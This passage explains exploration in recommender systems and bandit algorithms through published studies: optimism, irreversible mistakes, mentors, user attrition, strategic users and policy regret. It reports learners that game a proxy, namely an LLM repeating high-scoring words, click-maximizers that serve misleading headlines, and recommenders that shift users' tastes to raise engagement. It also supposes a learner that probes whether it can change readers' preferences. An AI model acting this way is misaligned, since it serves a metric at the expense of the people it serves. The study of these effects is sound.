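Google has also tested using language models to choose what to explore. A recommender trained only on its own records has little evidence about interests it has never offered a user. A language model can draw on general knowledge, for example by suggesting nature documentaries to someone who watches videos about photography and dogs.

In *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used one language model to propose new interests and another, trained on users' responses, to pick the proposals people were most likely to enjoy. In live tests, adding the second model increased positive playback, the share of videos that people finished, and the number of interests they engaged with, but slightly reduced novelty. The language models' suggestions were still more novel and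 better received than those of the platform's existing optimistic learner for choosing new interests, a version of LinUCB. This suggests that outside knowledge about what to try can help more than a bonus calculated from the platform's own records.

An earlier attempt to train the proposing model directly on predicted user feedback had failed. The model learned to repeat high-scoring words such as "cat" and "toys", and the share of its answers in the correct format fell from over 99 per cent to 2 per cent.

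In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that summarizes a user's interests and suggests related new ones. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04 per cent, the number of active users by 0.03 per cent and the number of topics users engaged with by 0.04 per cent. For someone who watches an hour a day, the increase in watch time is about a second and a half a day. Most of the improvement in satisfied watch time came from casual users.

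The platform showed videos from the suggested new interests 41 per cent less often than videos from existing interests, but users were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch them when they appeared. That doesn't prove the platform should show more of them, because the ranking model may have selected only the most promising ones, and users could be less likely to watch the ones it ranked lower.

Percentage gains were larger in a shorter test at the Chinese online retailer JD. *DEGR* (2026) describes a re-ranking system that raised a click-through measure on JD's homepage by 1.22 per cent over seven days. A version without its rule for exploratory variety raised the measure by 0.72 per cent. The test was too short to show whether the variety had any lasting value to shoppers.

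### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an experiment meant to reduce engagement. In 2022 a large Chinese short-video platform made videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one.

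During the campaign, these users spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app in those hours than the comparison group, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Luo and colleagues attribute this to "forced exploration". The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and rarely showed it to them, so it collected little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders produced that data, and the system then recommended more of what these users liked.

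Several patterns support this explanation. Recommendations shifted most towards the kinds of video that celebrity fans already tended to watch, and the shift outlasted the campaign. Use of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, stayed the same. But Luo and colleagues could not directly observe how the system chose what to recommend, and they cannot fully rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more.

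If Luo and colleagues are right, exploration corrected the kind of error that traps a greedy learner, and the platform benefited. The viewers got more videos they wanted to watch at an hour when the campaign was encouraging them to sleep. They measured viewers' use of the app but not their sleep or well-being.

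## When is a hopeful mistake never corrected or never repaired?

The sleep reminders worked as exploration because viewers' responses corrected an estimate that was too low. An optimistic learner, by contrast, acts on estimates that are probably too high, so it needs bad results to bring them down eventually and later rewards to make up for the loss in the meantime. Neither is guaranteed, because some hopeful beliefs are compatible with any number of failures and some mistakes are permanent.

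### A hope that no failure can refute

The learner's hope about science articles was easy to refute, because a high response rate, if real, would soon have shown in the data. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) describes a problem in which the data never show whether the learner's hope is correct.

The problem has two states, meaning situations in which the learner has to choose an action. The learner starts in the first state, where it has two actions. Neither ever leads to the second state, but the learner doesn't know this. It has never seen the second state, so in its most favourable model, that state gives the maximum reward, say 1, in every round, and the learner can stay there for ever.

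Suppose an action led to the second state with probability p. The learner would wait 1/p rounds on average and then earn 1 per round. Over T rounds its average reward would be roughly 1 − 1/(pT), which approaches 1 as T grows. A learner that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future therefore values repeating the action equally whether p is one in ten or one in a billion. Repeating it would be worthless only if p were 0, and no record of failures can establish that. After n failures in a row, the highest plausible value of p, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n, which is 1 per cent after 300 tries and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

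Ortner concludes that the learner chooses the action it expects to lead to the second state, even if the other action gives more reward. This conclusion depends on a tie-breaking rule, because both actions have a hopeful average of 1. A learner that breaks the tie by picking the action with the larger plausible p will pick whichever it has tried less, so it alternates between the two. If their rewards are 0.6 and 0.2, it averages 0.4 per round for ever, 0.2 less than if it always chose the better action. A different tie-breaking rule might happen to favour the better action, but optimism doesn't supply one.

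A hopeful mistake can also go uncorrected when a person might yet come to like something. Suppose a reader responds to 40 per cent of local news and has ignored every article about opera. The service's models allow for a small chance that each opera article will win the reader over, after which the reader would respond to every opera article. Because the change would be permanent, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify showing another. If the reader will never like opera, the service never learns this.

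Most algorithms avoid this by discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. If each visit counts 1 per cent less than the one before, showing opera is worthwhile only while p could exceed about 0.67 per cent, so the service stops showing it after about 440 ignored articles. If each visit counts only 0.1 per cent less, the service stops after about 4,500. How long the service keeps showing opera therefore depends on the discount rate, which contains no information about the reader.

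Another remedy is to assume that the learner can reach every state from every other, as some algorithms do, but this is false in Ortner's example. The learner could instead ignore states it has never visited, but Ortner shows that this fails if it starts in the second state and both actions there lead to the first, from which it cannot return. Because it has visited the second state, it can continue to assume, optimistically, that it can get back there.

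Ortner relates the example to Karl Popper's view that science progresses through hypotheses that observations can refute. As in Campi's argument, refutable optimism works because a learner whose hopes survive testing must be doing well. In this example, the promise has no deadline, so no shortfall can refute it.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows how easily the problem arises. In a standard taxi simulation, the program describes each situation by the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. This gives 500 combinations, of which 100 can never occur. The regret of UCRL, an optimistic algorithm, grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When the researchers removed the impossible combinations, UCRL learned normally.

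The paper's own algorithm, TUCRL, stops treating a transition it has never seen as possible after it has tried the action more than √(t/(SA)) times, where t is the round, S the number of states and A the number of actions. In Ortner's example this limit is 50 tries at round 10,000 and 500 at round one million. Because the limit rises, the learner occasionally treats the transition as possible again, and its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T.

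A theorem in the same paper shows that some such loss is unavoidable. Suppose the better state pays 1 per round, the learner earns at most ½ elsewhere, and the chance ε of reaching the better state is unknown. If ε is positive, an efficient learner should find the better state within a time that grows as some power of 1/ε. No algorithm can meet this standard for every positive ε and also keep its regret logarithmic when ε is zero. A learner that gives up early enough to avoid repeated waste will therefore miss some rare opportunities.

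A learner also can't correct an overly optimistic estimate of a reward it never observes. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies problems in which some rewards stay hidden. Its algorithm is pessimistic about rewards it has never observed but optimistic about other uncertain quantities. When some rewards can't be observed at all, this approach gives the best worst-case guarantee.

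### An informative option that does not look best

An optimistic learner can also abandon an option too early, because it tries an option for information only when that option might be the best one. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) shows how large the resulting loss can be with only three options.

Suppose the service sends each reader one of three digests. A digest's value is a weighted sum of its local and scientific content, with unknown weights. The mixed digest replaces a little local news with a short science item:

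| Digest | Local content | Science content | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Science | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The true weights are 1 for local content and 0 for science. Each response includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The service soon learns the weight for local content because it sends so many local digests. The mixed digest would be best if the science weight were above 0.5, since 0.02 × 0.5 makes up for the missing 0.01 of local news.

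The science digest measures this weight directly. The mixed digest measures it scaled by 0.02, so 1/0.02² = 2,500 mixed digests provide as much information about it as one science digest. Those 2,500 lose 25 units of value in total, while one science digest loses 1.

An optimistic learner nevertheless gets most of its information from the mixed digest. It stops sending the science digest once every plausible weight for science is below 1, because the local digest is then certainly better. To rule out the mixed digest, it would need to know that the weight is below 0.5, which takes four times as many observations.

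Suppose there are T = 1,000,000 rounds, the margin after n science digests is √(2 ln T / n), and the estimates stay at the true values. The learner stops sending the science digest after about 28 tries, although 110 would have settled the question. It gets the missing information from about 207,000 mixed digests instead, and its total regret is about 2,100. Sending 110 science digests would have resulted in a regret of 110.

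Lattimore and Szepesvári prove the general result with a slightly different third option, which is worse than the best option by ε. The regret of any standard optimistic algorithm eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times (ln T)/ε, while the best achievable regret is a constant times ln T, where the constant doesn't depend on ε. As ε shrinks, optimism can therefore be worse than necessary by an arbitrarily large factor. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, since it soon stops drawing models in which the science digest is best.

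These results describe the limit of infinitely many rounds on one fixed problem. Both methods have close to the lowest possible worst-case regret over all problems, and Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that one may doubt whether the limit matters in practice. But an extreme case shows the weakness. A purely optimistic learner never chooses an option that it knows has no reward, such as asking the reader a question, because that option isn't the best one in any plausible model.

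As one way forward, Lattimore and Szepesvári suggest building on information-theoretic ideas by Russo and Van Roy. Information-directed sampling is a method of this kind. For each option the learner estimates the regret from choosing it and the information it would provide about which option is best. It then picks the probabilities with which it will choose the options, so as to minimize

(expected regret)² / (expected information).

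In the digest example, the learner might currently estimate the regret at 0.001 for the local digest, because the mixed one could be slightly better, 0.01 for the mixed digest and 1 for the science digest. If information is measured by how much one response sharpens the estimate of the weight for science, the local digest provides 0, the mixed one 0.0004 and the science one 1. Combining the local digest with occasional mixed ones can lower the ratio of squared expected regret to information to 0.09. Combining it with occasional science digests can lower the ratio to 0.004, if about one reader in a thousand gets the science digest. The learner therefore chooses occasional science digests over occasional mixed ones, because they provide enough information to outweigh their higher regret.

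*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) simulates this three-option problem. Its new algorithms, which use an index similar to the ratio above, had much lower regret than LinUCB and a linear version of Thompson sampling. One of them did about as well as a form of information-directed sampling that attains the best possible rate in the limit. Both approaches still assume that the learner can tolerate the loss from an informative mistake.

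### When one mistake is permanent

Suppose a service recommends exercises to people recovering from injuries. A useless exercise wastes an afternoon, but an unsuitable one may do lasting damage that better recommendations later won't undo. The UCB1 algorithm begins by trying every option once, so it is certain to try any exercise that does such damage.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner faces two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward, with no evidence about which is which. Either choice has an even chance of landing it in the trap, where what it learns is of no further use. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without additional knowledge or help.

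Some guarantees define success in a way that hides this problem. They compare the learner with the best policy from its present situation onwards, so a learner in the trap counts as optimal because nothing it does there makes any difference. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* gives a guarantee of this type, in which the "maximum reward" the learner eventually obtains is the maximum still available after its earlier mistakes. Plaut and colleagues instead start the learner and a reference policy in the same place and let each face the consequences of its own actions.

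### Asking a mentor

A learner can get help from a mentor who shows it what to do, such as a physiotherapist who supervises the exercise service. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often a learner has to ask. In each round the learner sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these probabilities, and the learner's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The learner never observes the probabilities, and its only feedback is what the mentor does.

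The learner also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Write μ(x, a) for the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and m(x) for the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume a constant L such that, for any two situations,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

Local generalization means that if the mentor recommended an exercise for one patient, that exercise should be almost as safe for a very similar patient as the mentor's own choice would be.

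Their first result is that a learner's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe, while the learner is almost certain to cause it. This applies to learners that never ask and to those that ask regularly but too seldom.

The proof combines many small risks. Suppose patients differ by a single number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 20,000 sections. In each section, one of two exercises is completely safe, and knowing which one is safe there reveals nothing about the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong exercise carries a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 40,000, and one in 80,000 on average. A learner that makes a million recommendations and asks for advice 1,000 times gets advice about at most 5 per cent of the sections. It has to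 guess in the rest, and half of its guesses are wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.3 per cent.

In this construction the mentor's behaviour is too irregular to learn. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in a problem without catastrophes. For some of these classes, the situations must also not concentrate too heavily on a few hard cases. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor can both tend to zero.

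The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action and usually follows its prediction. Before doing so, it looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor demonstrated the predicted action. If none is close enough to the present one, it asks the mentor. The prediction method keeps mistakes infrequent, and the distance check makes each mistake less dangerous. The algorithm needs a reliable way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, but it doesn't need to know L.

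The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, in problems where some states are inescapable and the number of possible states is infinite. Allowing infinitely many states matters in practice because a surgeon's assistant or a recommender never sees exactly the same situation twice. The extension works because the learner never observes the risks, so the same behaviour is safe under every definition of risk that satisfies local generalization, including definitions based on the chance of moving to particular later states. Over T rounds, both the total shortfall from the mentor's reward and the number of requests grow more slowly than T.

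The share of rounds with a request may fall very slowly, though. In the 2025 paper's bound for avoiding catastrophe, this share is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T rounds, where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, that is about 3 per cent after a million rounds with one feature and 53 per cent with ten. These are upper bounds, so a learner might need less help in practice, but they don't guarantee that a learner facing varied people will soon manage alone.

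The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. A learner that matches a careless physiotherapist will be careless too, and it cannot find treatments that the physiotherapist would never choose. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier method by Kosoy that can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That method needs a finite number of states and candidate environments.

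### Doing nothing as a safe option

Some deployed systems may not have a mentor available. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what a learner can do alone if it can always abstain. In each round it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. In the exercise service, committing would mean recommending the standard programme, and abstaining would mean giving no recommendation.

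The learner knows that the programme helps typical patients, and it can measure how far each new patient is from typical. L is the most that the expected reward from committing can change per unit of distance. Patients arrive independently from a fixed population. The learner also knows the number of rounds, the amount of noise in the results, and L.

Even with these assumptions, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extremely unusual patients are common enough that the average distance is infinite. So can one that commits with some fixed probability regardless of distance. But even a cautious algorithm can't keep its regret small in every case. Suppose every patient is at distance T, where T is the number of rounds, and the programme either earns 1 on each patient or loses about LT on each. A single trial could wipe out the gains from all the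 other rounds, but never trying could forgo a total gain of T.

Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm whose regret, for any fixed population, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. It draws a boundary at distance ln T and abstains beyond it. Inside the boundary, it groups similar patients and commits for each group until the upper confidence bound on the group's reward is negative. The learner is therefore optimistic only where its losses are limited. With a million rounds and L = 1, the boundary is at about 13.8, and the learner loses at most about 14 units from a single mistake inside it.

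The regret bound is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

leaving out factors that depend on L and the noise. The second term covers the benefits lost by abstaining for unusual patients. With one feature and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 1.9 million, which is more than a learner could lose by always abstaining. The theorem therefore shows that cautious learning succeeds in the long run, but it doesn't show that it pays off over a million rounds.

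Liaw and Plaut also note that no error in their model is strictly permanent. More rounds can always make up for a loss of a given size, which is why the boundary moves outwards as T grows. That reasoning suits a company that adds up results across a million patients better than it suits the patient who got hurt. Abstaining may also cause harm if a patient without a recommendation gets no treatment.

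### Pessimism and guaranteed baselines

Pessimism is a more general way to be cautious, but the pessimistic learner in the first table of article responses would keep choosing local news. Each showing tends to raise the lower end of the range for local news, while the lower end for science stays at zero for lack of data. The learner avoids bad surprises but gets stuck on one option, as a greedy learner does.

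A mentor can reduce how much a learner misses by being cautious. Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), study a learner that plans for the worst of the models it still considers likely and can hand decisions to a mentor. The learner finds out from the mentor's actions things that its own caution would have kept it from learning. Plaut and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods of this kind need a prior that includes the true environment, or something close to it, and a practical way to update it. Both are hard to get in complicated environments.

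Conservative bandits, introduced by Wu, Shariff and colleagues in 2016, limit the loss from exploration rather than limiting the learner's expectations. The learner has a baseline option and must keep its total reward to at least a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned. Suppose the baseline is local news, with a known response rate of 40 per cent, and the service may lose at most a tenth of those responses, so it must average at least 36 per 100 readers. If it assumes that an untested article will get no response, it must show local news to nine readers before it can show the tenth something new, because 9 × 0.40 = 10 × 0.36.

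With an allowed loss of 1 per cent, the service must show local news to 99 readers for each experiment. Learning then takes ten times as many readers. The constraint limits how fast the service can learn at the start, but the service can speed up once a new option has done well, because good results add to its reserve.

Liaw and Plaut describe two assumptions behind such guarantees. The baseline must satisfy the constraint by a known margin, and no single action may violate it by more than a limited amount. A lost click meets the second assumption, but a serious injury doesn't, because no number of earlier good recommendations compensates for it. A constraint on the total also allows the service to impose all the bad experiments on the same few people.

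### When the user leaves

For a recommender, the most common permanent error may be losing a user. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a service whose recommendations affect how long people stay. Each user belongs to one of several types, which are hidden from the service. Users who click stay for another recommendation, but those who don't may leave for good.

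If all users are of the same type, the service should always show the same category, but not necessarily the one with the most clicks. The best category maximizes

P / (Λ(1 − P)),

where P is the probability of a click and Λ is the probability that a user who doesn't click leaves. A category with a click rate of 60 per cent that drives away 90 per cent of those who don't click earns 1.67 clicks per user on average. One with a rate of 50 per cent that drives away only half of them earns 2.

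With two types, the service can learn about a user from the fact that the user is still there. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example in which everyone leaves after the first recommendation they don't click:

| | Type X (40% of users) | Type Y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% click | 28% click |
| Category 2 | 40% click | 39% click |

A new user is more likely to click on category 2, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.39 = 39.4 per cent, against 36.8 per cent for category 1. A user who clicks with probability p on every recommendation averages p/(1 − p) clicks before leaving. Always showing category 1 therefore yields 0.633 clicks per user, and always showing category 2 yields 0.650.

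The best policy shows category 2 six times and category 1 from then on. Type X users are slightly more likely to click on category 2, so six clicks raise the probability that the user is type X from 40 to 43.7 per cent. Category 2 is still more likely to get an immediate click, at 39.4 per cent against 37.6. But category 1 will keep a type X user longer, and this now outweighs the greater risk of losing a type Y user.

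In this example, only about one user in 270 reaches the seventh recommendation, and changing category there adds only about 17 clicks per million users. But if a policy loses any fixed amount per user, however small, its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the example to prove that this happens to a learner that only compares categories, no matter how much data it collects, because it can never do better than always showing category 2.

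The difference is important with other numbers. Suppose one user in ten is of type X and clicks on 90 per cent of category 1 and 70 per cent of category 2, while the rest, of type Y, click on 10 per cent of category 1 and 50 per cent of category 2. Always showing category 1 gets 1.00 click per user, and always showing category 2 gets 1.13. Showing category 2 three times and then category 1 gets 1.26, because most users of type Y have left by the switch and the remaining users of type X stay for a long time.

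To learn such a policy, Ben-Porat and colleagues apply optimism to whole policies. Each user is one round, each policy is one option, and the reward is the user's total clicks before leaving. The learner follows the UCB rule. A few users stay for a very long time, so the totals have no upper limit, and the bonus has to be larger than usual for policies with little data.

This would not work with an unlimited number of policies. But Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, two categories and users who leave after their first missed click, at least one optimal policy changes category at most once. Very few users stay for many recommendations, so the learner only needs to consider changes within roughly the first ln T recommendations, where T is now the number of users. For a million users, the limit is 14 recommendations, which leaves 30 policies. The regret is at most of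 order √T · ln T, so the average loss per user tends to zero as T grows.

Optimism works again here because when an experiment drives one user away, the service can use what it learned with the next. The model assumes that new users keep arriving from the same population and that those who left don't warn them off. It also counts a departure only as lost clicks. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave open how to learn when there is more than one type of user and users may stay after a missed click, which is the usual situation on a real service.

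## What if people's responses mislead the learner or change because of it?

A learner that maximizes clicks can keep its regret low while readers lose more and more. Suppose option A is a thin article with a misleading headline, and option B is a useful article with a plain one. 30 per cent of readers click on A and 20 per cent on B, but each showing of B is worth 0.2 more to the reader on average. UCB1 learns only from clicks, and A's click rate is 0.1 higher, so by the bound given earlier it shows B at most about 9,200 times in expectation over 100,000 rounds. It shows A the rest of the time, and readers lose on average at least about 18,000 units of value compared with always seeing B.

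The regret in clicks is at most about 920 and grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but the loss in value grows by almost 0.2 each round. A service that chose between A and B at random would lose only 10,000 units, and a greedy learner that got stuck on B after an unlucky start would lose hardly any. When the options that get more clicks have less value, a learner that is better at getting clicks does more harm.

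A proxy that usually ranks options correctly still causes a milder form of the problem, because the highest measured reward is often an overestimate. Suppose each article's click rate equals its value plus a fixed error, such as the effect of its headline. If values and errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, error accounts for half of the top article's lead over the average. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the values, error accounts for nine-tenths of the lead.

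Choosing the option with the highest estimate plus bonus does not correct such errors. Showing an article more often corrects an estimate that was too high by luck, but an article with a misleading headline keeps getting clicks, so its estimate stays high and the learner's uncertainty about it shrinks. Exploration makes this problem more likely, because an optimistic learner eventually tries every article that could plausibly get the most clicks, while a greedy learner might never find the one with the most inflated click rate.

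### People who steer the learner

People may also give misleading responses on purpose, because they know the learner will act on them. Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) tested this on an optimistic learner in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*. Their algorithm looked for the highest point of a curve by repeatedly asking for its height at the position with the highest upper confidence bound. The 21 participants could see the whole curve and the algorithm's estimate and confidence band. They answered each question by moving a cursor up or down, and were free to give a false height.

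Participants completed 10 trials of ten questions and 20 trials of five. The score was the greatest true height among the points the algorithm had asked about so far. Most of the participants' answers were far from the truth, yet on average the score rose higher and faster than when the same algorithm received only true heights. In one illustration, a truthful third answer makes the algorithm search around a lower peak, while an exaggerated one makes it explore an unvisited region.

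The participants had the same goal as the algorithm, and 18 of the 21 had a background in computer science, technology or engineering. They could also see a display of the algorithm's estimates. In a small pilot without that display, people were much less able to steer the algorithm.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) looked for similar behaviour among a broader group of people. They recruited 750 participants to use a music player and analysed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so better or worse recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes.

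Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. Participants told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

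Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But those told about listening time also gave fewer likes and dislikes than those told nothing, although their instructions did not mention the buttons. This suggests that people already have their own ideas of what an algorithm tracks and adjust their behavior when they learn otherwise.

In a survey afterwards, some participants described liking songs they disliked in order to hear more of a genre. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they feared getting too many similar ones. ChatGPT classified 47 per cent of the answers as clear cases of steering on real platforms, 28 per cent as no steering and 25 per cent as unclear. These shares are rough because the classification varied a lot between runs. Steering was easier in the experiment than it usually is, because real platforms rarely explain what they track.

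### Why hiding a preference can help both sides

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user who avoids clicking on films they would enjoy. The platform recognizes only three kinds of user: those who like horror, those who like comedy and those who like both equally. Suppose the user enjoys 80 per cent of the horror films and 10 per cent of the comedies. The platform gains whenever the user clicks, and the user gains from clicking on a film they enjoy.

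If the user clicks on everything they enjoy, the platform concludes that they like both horror and comedy, because in its model a horror fan never clicks on a comedy. It then recommends equal numbers of each, and the user clicks on 45 films in every 100. If the user ignores all comedies, the platform concludes that they like only horror. It then recommends almost only horror films, and the user clicks on about 80 in every 100. The user misses a few good comedies, but both they and the platform are better off.

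But the platform's record is now misleading. Suppose the platform decides to recommend less horror because some of the films are too violent. Its data predict that this user will never click on the comedies it shows instead, but the user ignored comedies only because of how the old algorithm worked. Cen and colleagues prove that data collected under one algorithm cannot reliably predict a strategic user's behaviour under another. They also show that adding more kinds of user to the platform's model, which would normally help, can reduce the number of clicks the platform gets.

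A comparison of two algorithms can mislead for the same reason. Cen and colleagues point out in their report on the music experiment that a new algorithm might get more likes because users enjoy its recommendations less and try harder to correct them.

### When people find it hard to resist

Steering is harder for people who spend time on things they would rather not see. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who deliberately decides whether to open an item but cannot control how long they then spend on it. Some items are tempting and hold the user longer, while others are more rewarding. The platform wants to maximize time spent, so the user has to refuse tempting items to get rewarding ones.

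Write r(a) for the reward from a tempting item and r(b) for the reward from the better kind, and suppose the user gives each later item γ times the weight of the one before. Accepting tempting items for ever is worth r(a)/(1 − γ). Refusing one and getting better items from then on is worth γ·r(b)/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if γ exceeds r(a)/r(b), or equivalently if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

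The left side measures how many items ahead the user effectively looks. If r(b) is 1, the user must look more than 5 items ahead when r(a) is 0.8, and more than 20 when r(a) is 0.95. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts every tempting item, and the platform keeps recommending such items. This condition applies when enough other users really prefer the tempting kind that the platform shows it by default.

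Shirali shows that steering is easier when users can send a signal that slightly lowers their own reward. Suppose the user can click a button to show disinterest, which lowers their reward by 0.1, and tempting items hold people twice as long as better ones. With rewards of 1 and 0.8, the user then needs to look only 3.5 items ahead instead of 5, because the button lets them communicate what they want without always giving up the tempting item. These figures illustrate the effect but do not predict how much a real button would help, since the model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the platform understands their strategies.

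### Regret when earlier choices change later responses

Ordinary regret is the wrong measure when what a learner shows today changes how people respond tomorrow. Suppose a service shows the same reader either a quiz or a long article on each of two days. Quizzes get a slightly better response at first, but they leave the reader with less patience on the second day:

| | Day 1 | Day 2, after a quiz | Day 2, after a long article |
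|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Long article | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A learner that shows two quizzes earns 1.0. Ordinary regret compares this with what a long article would have earned each day given the reader's actual history, which is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The learner therefore has zero regret and appears to have done as well as possible. But showing long articles on both days would have earned 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

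Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture this difference. Write rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the reward in round t, which may depend on all the choices so far. The two measures, each taken for the option a that makes it largest, are the expected values of

ordinary regret = Σₜ [ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

policy regret = Σₜ [ rₜ(a, …, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ].

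In the example, the policy regret is 0.4. Policy regret and ordinary regret are equal if earlier choices don't affect later rewards. Otherwise, as Arora and colleagues point out, a learner can reduce its ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. If a service bores its readers until nothing interests them, every option earns the same reward and the service adds no further ordinary regret.

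No algorithm can keep its policy regret small in every environment. Suppose that starting with one particular option makes the reward 0 in every later round, while starting with any other makes it 1. A learner that starts with that option with probability p has a policy regret of about pT over T rounds. Its ordinary regret in the later rounds is zero, because it is already in a trap like the one in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

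The learner can do better if the effects wear off. Suppose a reader's response depends only on the current article and the five before it. Arora and colleagues have the learner show the same kind of article for a whole batch of rounds and treat the batch's average as a single result. In a batch of 100, earlier batches affect at most the first five rounds. If the learner's ordinary regret is of order √T, batches of about T^(1/3) rounds give policy regret of order T^(2/3). This method requires a starting algorithm whose guarantee holds when rewards change, such as EXP3, which randomizes its choices, rather than UCB1.

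In practice, effects may not wear off so quickly. Luo and colleagues found that late-night viewing was still higher eight weeks after the sleep reminders. Policy regret also compares the learner only with policies that always show the same option. If readers tire of anything they see every day, all of those policies do poorly, so the learner can do well by this measure while still serving readers badly. A fairer comparison would include policies that vary what they show, but the learner would then have many more policies to learn about.

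### Recommenders that change what people want

Policy regret also counts a reward the same whether a service has satisfied a person's preferences or changed them. A service that changed its readers so that they clicked on anything would have low policy regret.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes move towards whatever they expect to see. The researchers made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. They compared a short-term recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with a long-term one, which maximized engagement over a whole sequence of recommendations.

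They scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. In a third version, they trained the long-term recommender to maximize the sum of all three scores, which penalizes it for moving users away from the other two sets of tastes:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
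|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but the items people chose had about zero value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by 30 per cent and greatly improved the other two scores. The recommender was trained to achieve this improvement, so the result mainly shows that the method can avoid such shifts when the designer knows how tastes change. The penalty also worked when the recommender was trained on a model of users learned from records of their choices, which is closer to what a real service could do.

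The method assumes that the designer knows how people choose items given their tastes, though the estimates held up when that assumption was somewhat wrong. It also needs a standard for acceptable change, because even random recommendations influence people, and someone who is grateful to have discovered opera has moved away from their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes. They also designed the simulation so that changing people's tastes would help the recommender score better, so it cannot show how often real recommenders change people's tastes.

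Their recommenders did not use optimism, but it could strengthen the incentive. An optimistic learner that plans many rounds ahead might treat it as plausible that a reader can be led to click on almost everything. It would then have a reason to test whether it can change the reader's tastes, even if those tastes are fixed.

### Language models trained on users' approval

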